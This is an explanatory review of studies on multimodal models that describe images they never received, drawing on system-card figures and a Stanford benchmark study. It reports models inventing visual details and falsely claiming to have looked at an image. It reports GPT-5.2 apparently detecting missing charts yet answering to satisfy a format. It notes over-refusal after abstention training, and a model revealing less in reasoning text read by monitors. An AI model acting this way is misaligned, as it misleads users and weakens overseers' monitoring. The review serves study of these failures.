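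Developers often use reinforcement learning to make a model reason at length before it answers, which may hinder better grounding. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) lengthened a model's reasoning by steering its internal states and found that attention to the image fell as the reasoning got longer. In *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026), reasoning models gave significantly less attention to image tokens than the models they were built from.

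Some of this decline occurs simply because the text gets longer. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 576 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image gets 85% of it. With 2,000 text tokens, the image gets 22%, although each image token still gets as much attention as each text token. Zhang and colleagues found a slight rise in attention to the image, perhaps because their measure corrects for the number of tokens and their model reasoned only briefly.

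Less attention to the picture doesn't necessarily mean more errors, and the amount of attention didn't explain LLaVA's invented objects either. A reasoning model may already have written down what it needs from the picture. If it correctly wrote "the desk is bare" at the start, it can use that sentence later without attending to the desk again, but it would carry forward a mistake such as "there is a lamp" in the same way.

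In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) found that invented details arise mainly in associative steps, where the model moves from what the picture shows to things it associates with it. This suggests that the amount of association matters more than the length of the reasoning, so rewarding accurate visual statements during the reasoning might help more than limiting its length.

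### Training models to abstain

A model should report when it can't see something, such as a desk hidden behind an open door. After Zhu and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B with DPO, it refused nearly all unanswerable visual questions, but to judge what it learned, we also need to know how often it refuses questions that the picture does answer. The table applies the sensitivity formula to refusals, with hypothetical figures in the second column.

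| | Refuses unanswerable questions | Refuses answerable questions | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.1% | 1% | 1.20 |
| After, if it refuses few answerable questions | 96.9% | 5% | 3.51 |
| After, if it refuses most answerable questions | 96.9% | 75% | 1.19 |

In the last case, the model would be no better than before at telling the two kinds of question apart. InternVL's nearly unchanged score on MMMU makes that unlikely, at least for college-level questions.

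*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that models often refuse too much when they learn refusal from fine-tuning alone. It uses preference pairs to train the model directly to prefer answering when it can and refusing when it can't.

The fairest preference pairs would keep the question the same and change the picture. For "What colour is the lamp on the desk?", the preferred reply would be "white" when a white lamp is in view, "there is no lamp" when the desk is bare, and "I can't see the desk" when a door hides it. A model couldn't choose the correct reply from the wording of the question alone.

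The reason a model gives for refusing could also help show what it learned. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) keeps the unanswerable question fixed and examines how the answer and the stated reason change with different instructions, training methods and changes to internal states. If the stated reason is that a door is hiding the desk, a tester can at least check this in the photograph, then open the door in an edited copy to see whether the model answers.

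## Tests of deployed systems with the image removed

To test whether a model will say that it can't see a lamp, a tester can use a photograph in which a door hides the desk, or leave out the photograph. Leaving it out gives a less ambiguous result. If a model given a photograph reports a lamp on a desk labelled as bare, it may have misread a shadow, or the person who labelled the photograph may have missed a lamp. Without a photograph, the language model receives no image tokens, so any lamp it describes is made up.

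The correct reply is also clear: the model should report that no image arrived and ask for one. If it produces a mirage instead, we can rule out misperception, but the other diagnoses remain possible. The model may fail to detect that the image is missing and describe what such pictures usually show. Or it may detect that the image is missing but describe one anyway because the request calls for a description.

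A good result on this test is only weak evidence of how a model handles real photographs. Checking whether any image tokens arrived is much easier than checking whether a photograph contains a lamp, and a model could learn to do the first without the second. Testers also can't rely on accuracy to find out whether a model is inventing what it describes, because an invented answer can be true. If a user asks about the colour of a fire engine in a missing photograph, "red" will often be right.

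### Rewarding a model for admitting that a task is impossible

To discourage such inventions, OpenAI rewarded gpt-5-thinking during training for admitting that a task was impossible. OpenAI created some of these tasks by removing something essential from a request, such as the image that a question was about. Earlier models tended to make up an answer in that situation. This is preference training in the broad sense, because the reward reflects a preference for an honest admission over a plausible guess.

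OpenAI tested its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the charts removed. It classified 87% of responses from the earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% from gpt-5-thinking. This drop was larger than those in its tests with impossible coding tasks or broken browsing tools.

The reward probably explains much of the drop, but o3 and gpt-5-thinking differ in many other ways. The test also closely resembles the training, which included questions with their images removed. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a collection of underspecified, badly posed and unanswerable questions built by other researchers. Gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The model may therefore have learned to recognise particular kinds of missing input more than to admit ignorance in general.

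OpenAI's table also doesn't show how often models make the opposite mistake of reporting that a chart is missing when it is there. A full test would include the same questions with and without the charts.

### GPT-5.2 and the demand for an integer

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a sharp reversal, with GPT-5.2 Thinking answering most questions about charts that weren't there. Yet OpenAI describes its approach to safety for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5. The table gives what OpenAI calls the deception rate.

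| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Charts removed, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Charts removed, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool returns errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer". A model that obeys such a prompt can't also explain that the chart is missing. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction over abstaining.

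The figures support this as a partial explanation. The strict format raised GPT-5.2's rate by 35 points but made no difference to GPT-5.1's. Under the lenient format, however, GPT-5.2's rate was 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's, which the demand for an integer can't explain. A little over a third of the increase from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 under the strict format would therefore have occurred anyway.

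The effect of the format is also evidence about why the model gave these answers. If the two sets of questions are comparable, GPT-5.2 gave a number under the strict format for many missing charts whose absence it would have acknowledged under the lenient one. In those cases, it could apparently detect that the chart was missing but did not report it. This is closer to dishonesty than to a failure of perception, though a model that treats the format as binding may not intend to mislead anyone.

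An invented answer can still mislead people. A program that requests an integer will store the invented number as if someone had read it off a chart. Developers can remove the conflict between following the format and reporting a missing image by making a reply such as "no image" valid in that format. OpenAI could also train models to break the format when an essential input is missing.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.1 was already worse than GPT-5, because OpenAI describes the measure differently in the two system cards. In the GPT-5 card, it reports the share of responses it classified as deceptive, while in the GPT-5.2 card it describes a measure of whether the model attempts an answer. A model that admits the chart is missing and then offers a guess has attempted an answer without deceiving anyone, so the 9% and the 34% may not be comparable.

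OpenAI's other tests gave similar rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, at 17% and 17.6% for impossible coding tasks and 11% and 9.4% for broken browsing tools. Either the change of measure mainly affected the chart results, or GPT-5.1 had become worse at noticing missing images in particular.

In the last row of the table, by contrast, deception in ordinary traffic fell by almost four fifths. OpenAI estimated this by having other models monitor GPT-5.2's reasoning in large samples of conversations. The category covers many behaviours, including invented citations and false claims about what a tool returned, so a model can improve much on average while getting worse when an image is missing.

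### The Stanford mirage study

For a study of mirages published in March 2026, Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that they never supplied. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, birds, licence plates, newspapers and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions through developer interfaces (APIs) without general instructions. When a question could make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

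The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over the categories, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The newest version of a model sometimes did this more often than its predecessors.

The models sometimes invented very specific details. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and put the number of people in a crowd at 98. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. One configuration of Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a nonexistent newspaper as Spanish, and another identified it as Chinese. When Gemini models transcribed text that wasn't there, they introduced it with phrases such as "Based on the image provided", an explicit false claim to have looked at an image.

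Such disagreements suggest a way to detect mirages. If a model has an image, repeated runs should mostly agree about the image's main contents, whereas invented contents can vary. Asadi and colleagues propose a related check, comparing a model's answers with and without the image, as *Mirage Probes* does.

GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned that the image was missing or showed any uncertainty, and a response that did neither counted as a mirage. This rule would count a refusal to give medical advice as a mirage if the refusal didn't mention the image, and it would miss a detailed invention that ended with a note of caution. The overall pattern is probably too strong for such errors to explain. Results for single categories are less reliable because each category has only ten questions, so one response can move a model's rate by ten percentage points.

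**Instructions that assume an image.** Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a common evaluation instruction: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Although there was no visual evidence, most models now produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions.

The models had produced fewer mirages in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the APIs, perhaps because developers add safeguards to the chat interfaces. When the researchers added "Number of attachments: 1" to the request, the rates in the chat interfaces rose to levels similar to those through the APIs. This false statement gives the model some reason to believe that an image exists, so the results mix the invention of visual details with deference to the user. Such deference also made models describe a fourth waterlily in a picture of three.

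**Invented diagnoses.** The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a final diagnosis 200 times each for a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. Each time, they told the model there was one attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common responses, but the model named a disease much more often. Those diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

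Asadi and colleagues describe this as a bias towards pathology. It may arise partly because people are more likely to seek a diagnosis when something looks wrong, and because medical images on the web often illustrate diseases. A reassuring mirage can be just as dangerous. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray that nobody had supplied, GPT-5 wrote a structured report stating that there was no acute abnormality. A patient whose upload had failed might read such a report and not seek further help.

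### Benchmark scores without pictures

The same study tested how well models do on established benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) the questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and calculated

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On average, each model kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy. The averages for the benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

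These scores include lucky guesses. A model that picks at random from five options will be right 20% of the time. We can correct for this by subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies before dividing. We can do this with the published results for three models on three benchmarks, if we assume five options for each question in MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA (general medicine) and four for MMMU-Pro (academic subjects).

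| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MicroVQA | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedXpertQA | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
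| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about half of their success without the images, which is a serious problem for using these benchmarks to measure vision. Gemini 3 Pro kept much less. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit this claim. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA, it scored 37.9% and gained 39.9 points.

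The prompts in these experiments named the benchmark, which ordinary users wouldn't do, and this may also have helped the models. In a separate test, naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, presumably because the model had learned something about that benchmark in training.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model can't process images, the wording of the questions must reveal many of the answers. But the model had been trained on similar questions, so its score doesn't show that the frontier models relied on the same clues.

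The researchers' B-Clean method removes compromised questions by deleting every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each of the three benchmarks in the table. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, and from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro.

Lucky guesses could account for much of the deletion. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, even if every question required the image. The method also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random choice. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores can only be used to compare the models used for the cleaning. The cleaning changed which model came second on two of the three benchmarks.

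### What changes when a model is told to guess

The researchers also ran GPT-5.1 on the same three benchmarks with a sentence explaining that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three than when the image was removed without explanation, even though the model had the same evidence in both cases. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower with the explanation in 23 of the 30 subjects and higher in five.

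Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but can also draw on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as though it had an image. They haven't examined the model's internal states.

There are simpler explanations. The word "guess" may lead the model to reason less carefully, or to spread its choices among options it would otherwise dismiss. The added sentence also requires a written reason, which the original prompt doesn't. A control prompt that mentioned the missing image but called for the most careful answer possible would help separate these effects, as would testing other models.

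Researchers often screen benchmarks by telling a model to guess without the image and discarding the questions it gets right. If models do better when nobody mentions the missing image, whatever the reason, this screening will leave in some questions that don't need a picture.

The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 detects that the image is missing without being told. Its accuracy changed when the prompt stated that the image was missing, so it may not have detected this before. But it may also have detected it and still answered as the prompt seemed to require. To tell which happened, researchers would have to combine probes of the model's internal states with interventions on those states.

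### Why GPT-5 looks so different in the two tests

OpenAI classified 9% of gpt-5-thinking's responses to missing charts as deceptive, while the models in the Stanford study, including GPT-5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Part of the difference probably comes from what each test counts. The table applies the published descriptions of the three measures to some possible replies to a user who asks for the highest value in a chart but attaches nothing.

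| Reply | Deceptive, as for GPT-5? | Attempted answer, as for GPT-5.2? | Mirage, as in Phantom-0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No chart came through." | no | no | no |
| "I can't see a chart, but my guess would be 40." | no | yes | no |
| "40", after reasoning that notes the missing chart | yes | yes | yes |
| "40", after reasoning that describes an imaginary chart | unclear | yes | yes |

The last row could matter most, because an answer that agrees with reasoning about an image that wasn't there may not meet OpenAI's definition of deception. If GPT-5 often reasoned this way, the Stanford judge would have counted many mirages that OpenAI's classifier did not flag.

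The questions or the prompts must also have made a difference, because definitions can't fully explain the gap in how often the model attempted an answer. GPT-5.1 answered 44% to 48% of the questions on the three benchmarks correctly without images, so it must have attempted at least that many, and probably far more. In OpenAI's test with missing charts, it attempted only 34%. The Stanford benchmark prompts included the instruction that the model "MUST select exactly one answer", and multiple-choice options give a model more information than a bare question about a chart.

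Training may also have covered some kinds of question better than others. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for reporting that images were missing, but if many of its training tasks resembled the chart questions, the behavior may not have carried over to questions about birds or handwritten notes. The setting could also matter, since the same models produced fewer mirages in their chat interfaces than through the APIs.

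GPT-5 may also do better than the Stanford average of 60%, which covers all the models and categories. The study's text doesn't give GPT-5's own rate. The most direct way to settle the question would be to run one version of GPT-5 on both sets of questions with the same prompts and apply all three measures to the same responses.

### Missing attachments in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for cases where a model misrepresents what it has received. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the company tested for this with two sets of 500 prompts. One set contains requests, such as running code or querying a database, that require a tool the model doesn't have. The other contains prompts that refer to missing context, either an absent attachment or a template with unfilled placeholders.

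The second set is the closer match to a missing image, but it isn't limited to images. An unfilled placeholder is also visible in the text, so it may be easier to notice than a missing image. These results therefore can't be compared directly with the figures for missing charts.

| Share of prompts without an input hallucination | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 93.8% | 91.8% |
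| Unavailable tool | 84.8% | 89.5% |

The figures for Opus 4.7 come from a news report, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026). The two models' results for missing context differ by 2 percentage points, or 10 prompts in 500, which could easily be due to chance if each prompt ran once. The larger difference for unavailable tools is in the opposite direction, so neither model is better overall at recognising what it lacks.

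The labelling of these results has caused confusion. A reader of the Mythos Preview card noticed that the chart's caption seemed to describe the numbers as hallucination rates, although the chart's title and context suggested that higher was better. Mythos Preview invented missing context 94% of the time if the caption is read that way, but only 6% of the time if higher is better. The online summary labels the charts as non-hallucination rates, which fits the 6% figure. The news report treats higher scores as better but also describes them as hallucination rates of around 90%. It then compares them with OpenAI's rates of incorrect information in ordinary answers, which measure something else.

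Anthropic put this test under honesty and hallucinations in the April card and under self-awareness in the June card. Mythos 5 later did worse on missing context than several earlier models, so the April figures were not the start of a steady improvement.

### What later OpenAI reports measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) omits the missing-chart test from its baseline safety evaluations. Instead, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and measured how often the replies were deceptive. This gives a better idea of what users will encounter, but a failure that occurs only when an upload goes wrong would be hard to see in such a sample, even if the model handled nearly every such case badly.

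In the same document, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a health test, and lists this among GPT-5.4's main weaknesses when information might be missing. The test isn't specifically about images, but a model that asks for missing information less often may also be less likely to ask for a missing X-ray.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports large improvements in two other tests of deception. In one, a task requires a search tool that isn't available, and OpenAI counts the final replies that don't acknowledge that the tool is missing. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. It also misrepresented its work on coding tasks four times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include to discourage such behaviour,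 so the improvement seems to come from the model itself.

Measures of deception that use a model's reasoning text may become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra reveals less about its misbehaviour in its reasoning text than earlier models did, and that it can control this text better. A monitor that reads the text could miss cases where the model registers that an image is absent but doesn't write this down. The missing-image test has an advantage here because a tester needs only the input and the answer to see that a described chart doesn't exist.

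The section on deception gives no number for missing images, and one can't be inferred from the result for the broken search tool. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate with broken browsing tools barely changed, while the rate for missing charts under a strict format rose from 34% to 89%.
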